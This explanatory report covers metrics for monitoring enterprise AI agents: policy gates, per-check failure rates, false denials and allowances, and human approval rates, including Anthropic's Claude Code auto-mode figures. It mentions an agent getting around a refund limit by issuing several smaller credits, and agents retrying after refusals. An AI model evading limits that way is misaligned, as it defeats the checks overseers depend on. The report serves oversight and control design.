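# Operational and Board-Level Metrics for Monitoring AI Systems in Enterprises

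## What is monitored, and by whom

Many companies now let AI systems act on their records, money and customers, for example by correcting addresses, issuing refunds or sending out contracts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement after a system is deployed, including tracking, evaluation and plain data collection. A system is deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. The definition includes both a counter that updates every second and a review that somebody carries out once a quarter. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes wider matters such as how many companies adopt AI.

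The people who run an AI system use operational metrics to find and repair faults. Directors use board metrics to judge whether risk, control and results stay within the limits they approved. Risk and compliance staff work between these two groups and use some of both kinds of metric.

AI systems still need monitoring after they pass pre-release tests, because a good test result is weak evidence of how a system will behave months later. Rao and colleagues point out that most tests take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Vendors also change their products after the sale.

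The NIST report sorts monitoring into six categories, based on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Functionality monitoring checks that the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that its infrastructure gives steady service (a narrower sense of "operational" than in "operational metric"). Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact. The other three categories are security, compliance and large-scale social impacts. A company that lets an AI system spend money needs several of these at once, because a broken company rule is a compliance matter, a careless approval is a human factors matter, and an altered log is a security problem. Compliance took up a fairly small part of both the workshop remarks and the literature, and the difficulties people raised about it mostly concerned what to monitor.

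Business results get little attention too. A director would not learn much from response time or accuracy, yet a review by Naveed and colleagues found that most monitoring still concentrates on technical measures like these. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), who worked with a consortium that included Volvo Group and the Swedish Tax Agency, cite this review in *AI Application Operations* and treat monitoring as the link between technical signals and business outcomes.

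### From proposal to log

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as receiving a task in ordinary language and using a language model that selects, while the task is running, which actions to take, how many and in what order. A customer service agent might fetch a complaint, look up the account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it. The same agent may take different steps for the same task the next day.

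In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. A sentence recommending a refund is output and moves no money. The agent acts when it calls the payment tool, and Darapaneni and colleagues place the point of control at that call.

The agent first makes a proposal that names a tool and fills in details such as an order number and an amount. Before anything runs, software called a policy gate checks the proposal against company rules. The gate breaks those rules into predicates, which are single yes-or-no conditions such as "the amount is within the limit".

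*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) gives a detailed design of this step for agents that read screens and documents. Each type of action has its own list of predicates. For an email, the gate checks that the recipient is trusted, that the user intended the message and that the attachment is allowed. The gate then returns allow, ask or block. It asks when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. It blocks when the evidence contradicts the action, or when a required record of where the information came from is missing.

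Other designs have more outcomes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to intervene besides permission and refusal: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If a gate lowers a proposed refund from $90 to $60 and then lets it run, a company that counts only passes and blocks has to decide which to count it as.

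Escalation means sending a proposed action to a person for a decision. The tool call runs only if the person approves. Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is a step a policy calls for, and that the important choices are when to call for it and what to show the reviewer. They also warn that many agents can produce more requests than people can review carefully.

The last item is the log, which should record refusals as well as completed actions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design with a deterministic policy, in which the same recorded inputs always give the same verdict, so an outsider can rerun a decision months later and compare the results. Each log entry is cryptographically linked to the entries before it, which makes later tampering detectable. A cryptographic fingerprint of the log, called an audit anchor, is stored where the log's operator cannot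 change it, which adds protection against tampering by that operator.

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss breaches that arise from a combination of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company, where each step may be permissible on its own. To catch such a breach, the gate needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

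Most of this literature consists of proposals. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework with no experiments. Tallam built the core of a policy engine and measured decision times in single-digit microseconds, which suggests that the checking itself need not slow an agent down. Tallam leaves a full-system trial against a live benchmark as the next step. The path from proposal to log is best read as a design that several authors have proposed in similar form, not as a survey of what companies have installed.

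### An invented example: the refund agent

The following retailer is fictional, and so are all its figures. The retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. Over 28 days the agent proposes 40,000 refunds, and the policy gate evaluates five predicates on every one:

- The customer's identity is verified.
- The amount is within the limit.
- The order is eligible for a refund.
- The agent's authority is current, meaning that nobody has withdrawn it and it has not expired.
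- The refund does not duplicate an earlier one.

The retailer uses two thresholds for refund amounts. If a refund exceeds the upper threshold, the predicate fails and the gate blocks the refund. A refund between the two thresholds counts as large, and a member of staff decides whether to approve it.

| Stage | Refunds | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Agent proposes a refund | 40,000 | Gate evaluates all five predicates |
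| At least one predicate fails | 2,000 | Gate blocks the refund |
| All five pass, ordinary amount | 35,000 | Refund runs with no human decision |
| All five pass, large amount | 3,000 | Refund goes to staff |
| Staff approve | 2,910 | Refund runs |
| Staff refuse | 90 | Refund does not run |

The agent pays out 37,910 refunds, and staff review fewer than one in twelve of them before payment. The gate evaluates predicates 200,000 times. The retailer plans to anchor its log every hour, or 672 times over the period, with about 60 new proposals between anchors.

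These records provide three diagnostic metrics. One is the per-predicate failure rate, which is the number of times a predicate failed divided by the number of times the gate evaluated it. The retailer needs five such rates and can't calculate them from the total of 2,000 blocked refunds, because one refund can fail several predicates.

The approval rate is the share of escalated actions that staff approve, here 2,910 out of 3,000, or 97%. It depends on which actions the gate escalates, so it should be reported with the escalation rate, which is the share of proposed actions that go to staff, here 3,000 out of 40,000, or 7.5%. A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that reviewers barely look. To tell which, the retailer would need the catch rate, which is the share of wrong escalated refunds that staff refuse. It can't be calculated from the table because nobody has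 established which of the 3,000 escalated actions were wrong.

Anchor freshness is the time since the latest moment up to which a verified anchor covers every log record. Lower is better. With hourly anchoring, it should climb to a little over an hour and then drop back. If it reads nine hours, either anchoring or verification has stopped working.

### The same records, different questions

An engineer on the refund system starts by checking which predicate failed for the 2,000 blocked refunds, when the failures began, and what changed just before. A jump in identity failures an hour after an update to the login service looks more like a broken connection than a wave of fraud. The engineer needs individual records within minutes or hours because customers with valid claims are waiting for their money.

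The risk officer cares more about whether the controls work than about any single failure. The officer checks whether one tired employee approved most of the 2,910 large refunds, at a few seconds each, and whether the threshold for "large" is sensible, given that 35,000 refunds went out with no human decision. The officer will also compare the log with an outside source. Suppose the payment system shows 38,110 refunds by the agent, but the log contains records of only 37,910. Then 200 payments have no matching record, and every rate that the retailer calculates from the log leaves them out. Coverage, the share of AI systems or actions that a metric includes, would be about 99.5% of payments here. The missing payments deserve more attention than their small share suggests, because nobody checks payments that bypass the gate.

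Directors are further from daily operations than managers because a board has a different job. Managers run the company. They choose the agent, write the rules for the gate, staff the review desk and repair what breaks. The board appoints and oversees the most senior managers, approves the main limits on risk and holds management to account for staying within them. Its legal duties vary by country. Because the board meets only from time to time and depends heavily on what managers choose to report, somebody has to condense the operational detail for it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes one way to do this for technology risk in general. Individual systems and organizations keep risk registers, which are lists of known risks, and these are combined into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise.

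A director might ask how much money the refund agent could pay out wrongly before anyone stopped it, and whether that sum is within the company's risk tolerance, the board-approved limit on a particular risk. Averaging the engineer's numbers would not answer either question, because the table shows how many refunds were made but not their value. The retailer also has to track refund amounts, losses and recoveries.

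The director will also want to know who must report a problem. A company can decide this in advance by setting triggers, which are values or events that oblige a named person to act or inform the next level. For example, the retailer could decide that if anchor freshness exceeds six hours, the head of payments must tell the risk officer the same day.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) offers an example of a short list of metrics for leaders, although the list is meant for an internal governance council, not a board. It proposes tracking the share of agents with a named accountable owner, the number of agents running without active ownership or approval, and the share operating outside their approved configuration. Each metric shows whether anybody is in charge, though none would help an engineer fix a failed identity check. The targets need more caution.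 At the highest of four maturity levels, 99% of agents have a named owner, a figure based on expert judgement, and at most 3% operate outside the approved configuration, which is an assumption. Both figures were used in a simulation, and neither was measured in hospitals.

### No standard set, and no settled names

No standard defines the per-predicate failure rate, the approval rate and anchor freshness as a set, so the definitions above are working definitions, and a company may well use others. Participants in the NIST workshops complained more broadly of a lack of standards to monitor against, and Rao and colleagues quote a warning from Morales and colleagues that performance measures can be misleading without standard metrics. The report also left open who should monitor and how often.

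NIST may issue guidance on monitoring AI systems. In November 2026, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency will examine how logging practices should change and may establish common concepts for tracing what AI systems do. The road map sets no deadlines.

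Metrics with similar names can be calculated differently. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses "confirmation-gate activation rate" for the share of sensitive test scenarios in which the system held an action for human approval. For the refund agent, this rate would cover only the large refunds and come to 100%, since all 3,000 went to staff, while the escalation rate, which is a share of all proposals, is 7.5%. The same paper's "human intervention rate" combines approvals, manual corrections and the occasions when a person had to clear up an ambiguous request. Two companies could both report human intervention at 8% and mean different things by it, so such a figure is of little use without its numerator, its denominator and the period it covers.

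## Tracking which policy checks fail

An engineer can't fix anything knowing only that the refund agent's gate blocked 5% of proposals. The gate also has to log the result of every predicate on every proposal, including the passes, because they make up most of the denominator in each predicate's failure rate.

Each log entry needs the proposal's identifier, the time, the name of the predicate, the version of the policy in force and the result. The result is pass, fail or "could not be evaluated", as when the order database does not respond.

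The failure rate is then fails ÷ (passes + fails), which excludes unevaluated predicates, and the team reports their number separately. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a gate for fleets of agents, treats unknown cases this way in its tests on Android phones. Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, defines seven states for a test result: pass, fail, not applicable, unresolved, invalid evidence, incomplete evidence, and evaluator error. An unknown result never counts as a pass. Bousetouane wrote these rules for evaluations of agents, but they suit a live gate too. For example, different people handle a refund that is ineligible because the order was delivered 200 days ago and a data fault that left an order without a delivery date.

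The team also has to know what the gate does when a predicate gives no result. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets the action run if a check crashes, so that bugs in the gate do not block valid work. Kaptein and colleagues argue that where regulation requires guarantees, nothing should run while the policy software is unavailable. With the permissive design, a broken predicate stops producing failures, so its failure rate falls, which looks like an improvement. The team would see the problem only by counting unevaluated predicates.

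Some software does not record which condition in a rule failed. AWS's documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies*, gives the example of a rule that permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is under $500. A refusal under this rule does not show which of the two conditions was not met. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reproduces a December 2025 log entry that gives only "no determining policies" as the reason for a refusal. To measure how often each condition fails, a team has to write a separate named rule for each.

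### Gates that stop at the first failure

In some gates, including Reddy and colleagues', the first check to reject an action decides the outcome and the later checks never run. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested banking gates that work the same way. This is efficient, but it distorts the failure rates of the later checks.

Suppose the refund gate runs its checks in the order identity, amount, eligibility, authority, duplicate. In month one, 200 refunds fail two checks. Assume all 200 are for orders the retailer has already refunded, so they fail both the eligibility and duplicate checks. If the gate runs every check, the duplicate check fails 360 times in 40,000 evaluations, or 0.9%. If the gate stops at the first failure, it never runs the duplicate check on those 200 refunds or on any other refund that has already failed.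 The duplicate check then fails 160 times in 38,160 evaluations, or 0.42%. If an engineer later moved the duplicate check ahead of the eligibility check, its failure rate would rise to 0.93% even though the refunds had not changed.

The gate can avoid this by running the remaining checks for the log even after the first failure decides the outcome. This adds little work when a check only reads data. If a check is expensive, such as a paid call to a fraud service, the retailer may prefer to stop at the first failure. It should then show how many times each check ran beside its failure rate, and treat a change in the order of checks as a new policy version.

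### Checks that depend on earlier steps

Many policy checks can run only while the agent is working. Of the eight example policies that Kaptein and colleagues list, three need only the agent's registered details and the time of day, so a company can check them once, before the task starts. They test whether the agent's definition has changed since registration, whether its purpose and owner are on file, and whether it may run at that hour. The other five depend on what the agent has already done or is about to do. For example, one blocks access to personal data unless an earlier step has classified that data.

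*LedgerAgent* (2026) has 28 predicates for simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, and some of them also depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent may add a flight to a reservation only if that flight appeared in an earlier search result. The refund agent's duplicate check similarly depends on which refunds have already gone out when it runs, so tests before launch can't measure its live failure rate.

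When a LedgerAgent predicate fails, the gate returns the action to the model with the name of the predicate, and the model can try again, so one customer request may produce several failures. Reddy and colleagues counted 132 rejections in 250 trials, but only 83 trials contained a rejection. In one task the agent kept failing the same check and never found a permitted way to finish. The refund team should give all attempts at one request a shared identifier. It should report both failures per proposal and requests with at least one failure, so that readers don't mistake a single stuck agent for many bad refunds.

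An action can also be blocked when no predicate has clearly failed. Kaptein and colleagues allow a policy to return a probability of violation between 0 and 1, and they combine the policies into the probability that at least one is violated:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which may be high enough to block the action. A team using such a system has to log the individual scores, because a count of failures would not explain the block. The scores need careful interpretation because, in the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe, they indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates.

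### Two months with the same total

The refund gate runs all five yes-or-no checks on every proposal, so each check runs 40,000 times a month (counted as 28 days).

| Predicate | Month one: failures | Rate | Month two: failures | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity verified | 400 | 1.00% | 400 | 1.00% |
| Amount within limit | 800 | 2.00% | 100 | 0.25% |
| Order eligible | 600 | 1.50% | 1,300 | 3.25% |
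| Authority current | 40 | 0.10% | 40 | 0.10% |
| Not a duplicate | 360 | 0.90% | 360 | 0.90% |
| All failures | 2,200 | 1.10% | 2,200 | 1.10% |
| Refunds blocked | 2,000 | 5.00% | 2,000 | 5.00% |

There are more failures than blocked refunds because 200 refunds each month fail two checks. The 1.10% is all failures divided by all 200,000 evaluations, and the 5% is blocked refunds divided by proposals. Both percentages are the same in month two, so a dashboard with only the totals would not show that amount failures fell by seven eighths and eligibility failures more than doubled.

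### Finding the cause of a change

The team can check the policy version first, because a changed limit is easy to confirm. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate that stores a fingerprint of the policy set with each decision, so that an engineer can rerun an old request under the old rules. Before a new policy version goes live, the team can also run stored cases through it and list every decision that would change. The retailer can likewise run the 40,000 proposals from month one under month two's policy. If about 100 fail the amount check, the new limit explains the drop, but if 800 still fail, the proposals themselves have changed. For checks that depend on outside records, such as eligibility, the rerun needs the order data as it stood at the time.

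If the proposals have changed, the agent's behaviour may have changed too. A model update may have made the agent offer partial refunds, which are smaller. A worse possibility is that the agent is getting around the limit by issuing several credits, each below it, as a support agent does in an example from Tallam. The amount failure rate falls in both cases, so the engineer adds up the refunds for each order to tell which has happened. If several small refunds total more than the limit, the agent is getting around the check, and the retailer needs a predicate that checks the total.

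The rise in eligibility failures could come from missing data. For example, if a delivery company stops sending delivery dates and the rule wrongly treats a blank date as a failure, the extra failures would begin at a particular hour and nearly all involve that company. If a faulty rule in a new policy version caused the rise, the failures would begin with that version and affect orders from every delivery company.

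*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives an idea of how often the rules or their data are at fault. It examines 22 test runs in which a checking system raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, which the list of approved recipients did not reflect. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous. Two of the 15 runs also contained a real error by the agent, so an engineer who finds a data fault should still check what the agent did.

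Failures caused by an attack tend to come from a few accounts, often new ones, that submit similar claims and change one detail at a time. In that case, more failures may mean that the gate is working. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 trials, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

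Teams can avoid some of this investigation by testing new rules before enforcing them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a period in which a new policy only flags actions. AWS's product supports this with "log only" rules, which run on live requests alongside the enforced rules without affecting the decision. The retailer should exclude these trial failures from its ordinary failure rates, since they blocked nothing.

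### False denials and false allowances

The failure rate doesn't show how often the gate blocks an action it should have passed (a false denial) or passes one it should have blocked (a false allowance). The rate would be 5% whether all 2,000 blocked refunds were improper or all came from customers with valid claims.

Reddy and colleagues show that a count of failures can mislead. They compared each rejection on a simulated airline benchmark with the correct sequence of actions. The check on whether a booking could be cancelled rejected 161 actions, all correctly, while the check on baggage allowances rejected 42, 40 of them by mistake. A chart of failure counts would have made the baggage check look less important, without showing that almost all its rejections were wrong.

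False allowances are harder to find because the action goes ahead. In the same benchmark, run without gates, 78% of a small model's failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message.

To estimate both errors, the retailer has to draw random samples and have people decide the right outcome for each refund, preferably without seeing what the gate did. It should sample blocked and passed refunds separately. Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the 2,000 blocked refunds and find that 50 (25%) were valid. That suggests about 500 false denials in the month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 380 to 620. They also examine 1,000 of the 38,000 refunds that passed every predicate and find five that should have failed. That suggests about 190 false allowances, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 60 to 440.

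| Estimated refunds | Gate blocks | Gate passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Should pass | 500 | 37,810 |
| Should be blocked | 1,500 | 190 |

The same 190 false allowances are 0.5% of the refunds that passed but 11% of those the gate should have blocked. The 500 false denials are 25% of blocked refunds but 1.3% of valid ones. Published definitions use different denominators. Tallam's false-deny rate, as worded, is a share of blocked actions, while OpenAgentFlow and *AgentGuardian* (2026) divide false denials by the cases that should pass. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide false allowances by all cases, which gives a low figure whenever most cases are harmless. A customer service manager will probably want the share of valid refunds that were denied (1.3%), and a risk officer the share of invalid refunds that were allowed (11%).

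*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that its system prevented 99.7% of violations over 48 hours of operation. The system missed about 37. Since 37 is roughly 0.3% of the 12,000 recorded traces, the 99.7% appears to be calculated from all traces, and the share of actual violations that got through may be much higher. The breakdown of missed violations by cause is more useful than the overall rate. In about 15 cases the block came too late, about 13 depended on whether something counted as personal data, and about nine had incomplete records.

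Adding rules raises the number of valid actions that fail at least one. If each of 23 rules wrongly rejects 1% of valid actions, and the errors are independent, about 21% of valid actions will fail at least one rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tests 23 rules, therefore also uses a measure that counts each valid action once, however many rules wrongly reject it.

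Random sampling is inefficient when false allowances are rare. Another approach is to run a second checker silently beside the gate and have people review the disagreements. *Owner-Harm* (2026) did this on 30,204 live calls over at least 11 days. The two checkers agreed on 99.47% of calls. In 157 of the 161 disagreements, the new checker objected to an action that the existing rules had passed. A manual review of a sample confirmed that these were real misses, while the other four were false denials by the new checker. The system's own developer did the review and knew the new checker's verdicts, so the numbers need independent confirmation. The method also can't find an action that both checkers wrongly pass.

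### Small counts and alert thresholds

The refund agent has 40 authority failures in 28 days, or about 1.4 a day. If they occur independently, four or more will occur by chance on about one day in 18, so an alert set at four would give a false alarm once or twice a month. Six or more should occur by chance on fewer than one day in 250. With so few failures, the retailer could also have someone review all 40.

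For larger counts, the usual random variation is roughly the square root of the expected number. Month one averages about 21 eligibility failures a day, with a usual variation of about five, so an alert at 36 is about three times that variation above the average. Month two averages 46 a day and would probably trigger the alert on the first day. Amount failures drop from about 29 a day to fewer than four, which an alert with only an upper limit would miss, so the thresholds need a lower limit too. On days with unusual volume, such as after a sale, the team should calculate the expected number from that day's evaluations. Retries by one stuck agent arrive in clusters, so real counts vary by more than the square root of the expected number.

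Every extra alert adds false alarms. If each predicate has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, five predicates will produce about 1.4 false alarms in 28 days. A company with hundreds of predicates can't investigate every alert and will need stricter alert limits for most predicates.

Small samples also make error rates uncertain. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that uses a model instead of fixed predicates to check risky actions. According to gu-log (2026), a site that restates Anthropic's early figures, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Bousetouane's specification withholds reliability rates based on fewer than five tasks, which is a very low minimum.

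Some triggers use counts instead of rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a rule that can return the agent to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A rule like this catches a stuck agent within minutes, long before a monthly rate would change.

A predicate that never fails is also worth reviewing, because it may be broken or duplicate a check elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues found that their gates added little in a retail benchmark whose tools already refused forbidden actions. A bug in the gate also blocked corrected attempts that the tools would have accepted.

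### Evidence from tests

Tallam proposes 11 metrics for policy gates, including the false-deny rate. They are part of an architecture that makes each decision in one place, the "reasoning plane", and enforces it in four others: network, identity, endpoint and data. Mediation coverage is the share of seven points in an agent's work at which the system can step in. A gate that can step in only immediately before an action takes effect scores one in seven. Decision debuggability is the time an engineer needs to reproduce a disputed refusal and trace it to the responsible clause, which the refund team could start measuring now. The escalation rate has a target range because sending too few actions to people is a fault, and so is sending too many.

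In Tallam's test with simulated agents, the policy software correctly worked out the agent's remaining authority in all 5,000 generated delegation chains. This supports the logic behind a predicate like "authority is current", but it gives no false-deny rate because the test involved no real requests.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues measured errors in their gate, VeriWeave Govern, which can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. A matching prohibition always takes precedence, and missing evidence leads to review. They tested the gate on 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services. It chose the right outcome in 98.9% of cases, with no false allowances. Removing the evidence checks raised false allowances to 28.7% of all cases, and removing the precedence rule for prohibitions raised them to 21.2%.

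The answers to the synthetic cases were based on the same kind of rules that the gate enforces, so the near-perfect score mainly shows that the software applies its rules correctly. The 28.7% depends on how many cases the generator created in which evidence decides the outcome, so it is not a figure a company should expect in its own operations. Tests like these are useful for catching a bad policy update before release.

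A second test used 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing VeriWeave's decisions, and agreed on all of them. They marked 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave matched their labels on 120 cases and sent the other 30 to review, though the labellers would have allowed them. The paper reports a false-review rate of 20%, based on all 150 cases. The rate is 37.5% of the 80 cases that the labellers would have allowed, which is a heavy load for review staff. The errors occurred because the developers had written the rules more cautiously than the labellers thought necessary.

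VeriWeave again had no false allowances, but only 70 of the cases should have been stopped. Zero errors in 70 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% even if those cases had been a random sample of real requests, which they weren't. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better overall, with four errors and no false allowances. The paper gives Gemma's false-review rate as 2.67%, which counts all four errors, but only one of them qualifies under the paper's formula, which makes the rate 0.67%.

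In their banking study, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González examine a different weakness, explanations that meet a rule in form but contain nothing useful. They gave the model Llama 3.1 70B synthetic cases such as credit approvals and fraud alerts, 300 for each test condition. In one arrangement, the model applied a written policy by itself. In the other, fixed gates decided the clear-cut cases, and software checked the model's reasoning on the rest. When the model deferred a case, a word-based checklist scored whether it named specific details and explained why they prevented a decision. A deferral that scored below 0.3 on either point counted as empty. One that asked for further review "due to the complexity of the situation" scored 0.25 for specific details.

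Under the written policy alone, 27% of deferrals were empty, against 7.4% with the gates. The model deferred few cases under the written policy, though, and the difference is not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.162). It became significant when the researchers removed information from the cases (45% against 9%). The comparison also favours the gates by design, because deferrals written by a gate use a template and automatically get a perfect score. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself in the gated system were still empty. The gates lowered the overall rate by taking some decisions away from the model, not by improving its explanations.

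With the gates, the share of correct decisions rose from 42% to 91%. Part of that gain may come from the test's design, because the researchers set the correct answers with rules that use the same risk scores, warning flags and completeness measures as the gates. The study tested one model on invented cases, so it can't show how often a bank's live system produces empty deferrals. It does show that a check such as "a reason is present" can pass even when the reason is useless, so a bank that relies on one should have people read a sample of the reasons that passed.

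## Reading human approval rates

Staff approve 97% of the 3,000 large refunds they review, but either careful or careless reviewing could produce that rate. Suppose two teams, A and B, each review all 3,000 refunds and refuse 90. An investigation later finds that staff should have refused 30 of the 3,000.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate (approved ÷ escalated) | 97% | 97% |
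| Bad refunds refused | 27 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 13% |
| Bad refunds paid | 3 | 26 |
| Sound refunds refused | 63 of 2,970 | 86 of 2,970 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The wrongful refusal rate here is the share of sound escalated refunds that staff refuse. Team B is worse on both kinds of error, but the two teams would look the same on a dashboard that shows only the approval rate.

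Overall accuracy would not help much either. Team A made the right decision on 97.8% of refunds and team B on 96.3%, but a reviewer who approved every refund without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

The approval rate is insensitive because bad refunds are rare. If b is the share of escalated refunds that are bad, c is the catch rate and w is the wrongful refusal rate, then:

approval rate = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × w]

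If b is 1% and the catch rate falls from 90% to zero, the approval rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points. A small rise in wrongful refusals could cancel out that increase.

### What a high approval rate can mean

The agent may simply be making good proposals. If 1% of escalated refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

The gate may also be escalating refunds that nobody needed to check. Escalation precision measures this as the share of escalations later judged warranted, but the retailer has to decide what "warranted" means. If only bad refunds count, precision is 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. That definition seems too strict, because a reviewer is also useful when the evidence is unclear, even if the refund turns out to be sound. If later reviewers find that 600 of the 3,000 refunds needed a person's judgement, precision is 20%, and the other 2,400 reviews used staff time for little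 benefit.

A rule for escalating cases to a person can have high precision and still miss most of an AI agent's errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on 60 fraud cases, and the agent reached the correct verdict in 39. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a confident fraud classifier. The rule escalated two cases, both agent errors, so its precision was 100%, but the agent was also wrong in 19 of the 58 cases that stayed automatic. The researchers designed the rule after seeing the agent's failures, so it might do worse on new cases.

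The remaining possibility is that reviewers approve without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach. The same could happen with refunds. If staff refuse a $300 refund and then approve the agent's second request for $250, the log shows one refusal and one approval, even though the customer got most of the money. The shared identifier for repeated attempts at one request would link these two entries.

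People who get tired of prompts may turn them off, and the approval rate then omits the actions that run without review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the action had automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both).

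### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its March article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Neither article explains which users or period its figure covers, so the rise is not good evidence that people became less careful.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast is consistent with reflexive approval, but users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. The 97% also leaves out a lot of activity, because a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

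The company also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

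The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only six that testers blocked. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the 11% that auto mode misses.

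The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic does not say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing was not random, testers who click quickly may have seen more prompts before it, and part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

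Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The design favours the classifier in some ways, because testers had no code of their own to protect and little reason to fear the consequences. The article doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't give a wrongful block rate for the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. The 0.4% wrongful block rate the company published in March came from a different set of actions.

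Its data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The article doesn't describe random assignment to the two modes, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

Outside evidence on the classifier is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous permissions and found a miss rate significantly above the 17% that Anthropic had reported in March, particularly because auto mode did not monitor file edits. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure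 themselves.

The study's 13.6% catch rate may not apply to a refund desk. Its staff review refunds as their main job, whereas the study's testers were trying to get coding work done. Still, the study shows that paid professionals can have a very low catch rate, which is a good reason for a refund desk to measure its own.

### User studies of people checking agents' work

Reviewers can catch only the problems they can see on the approval screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the next step gives the reviewer no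 reason to refuse.

In one experiment, 20 volunteers used each of four approval screens, and the 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposed actions were bad. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the bad actions and 92% of the sound ones. The fullest screen showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement connecting it to earlier steps. People using it approved 24% of the bad actions and 86% of the sound ones, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

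Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced approvals of bad actions to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the fullest screen could be due to chance.

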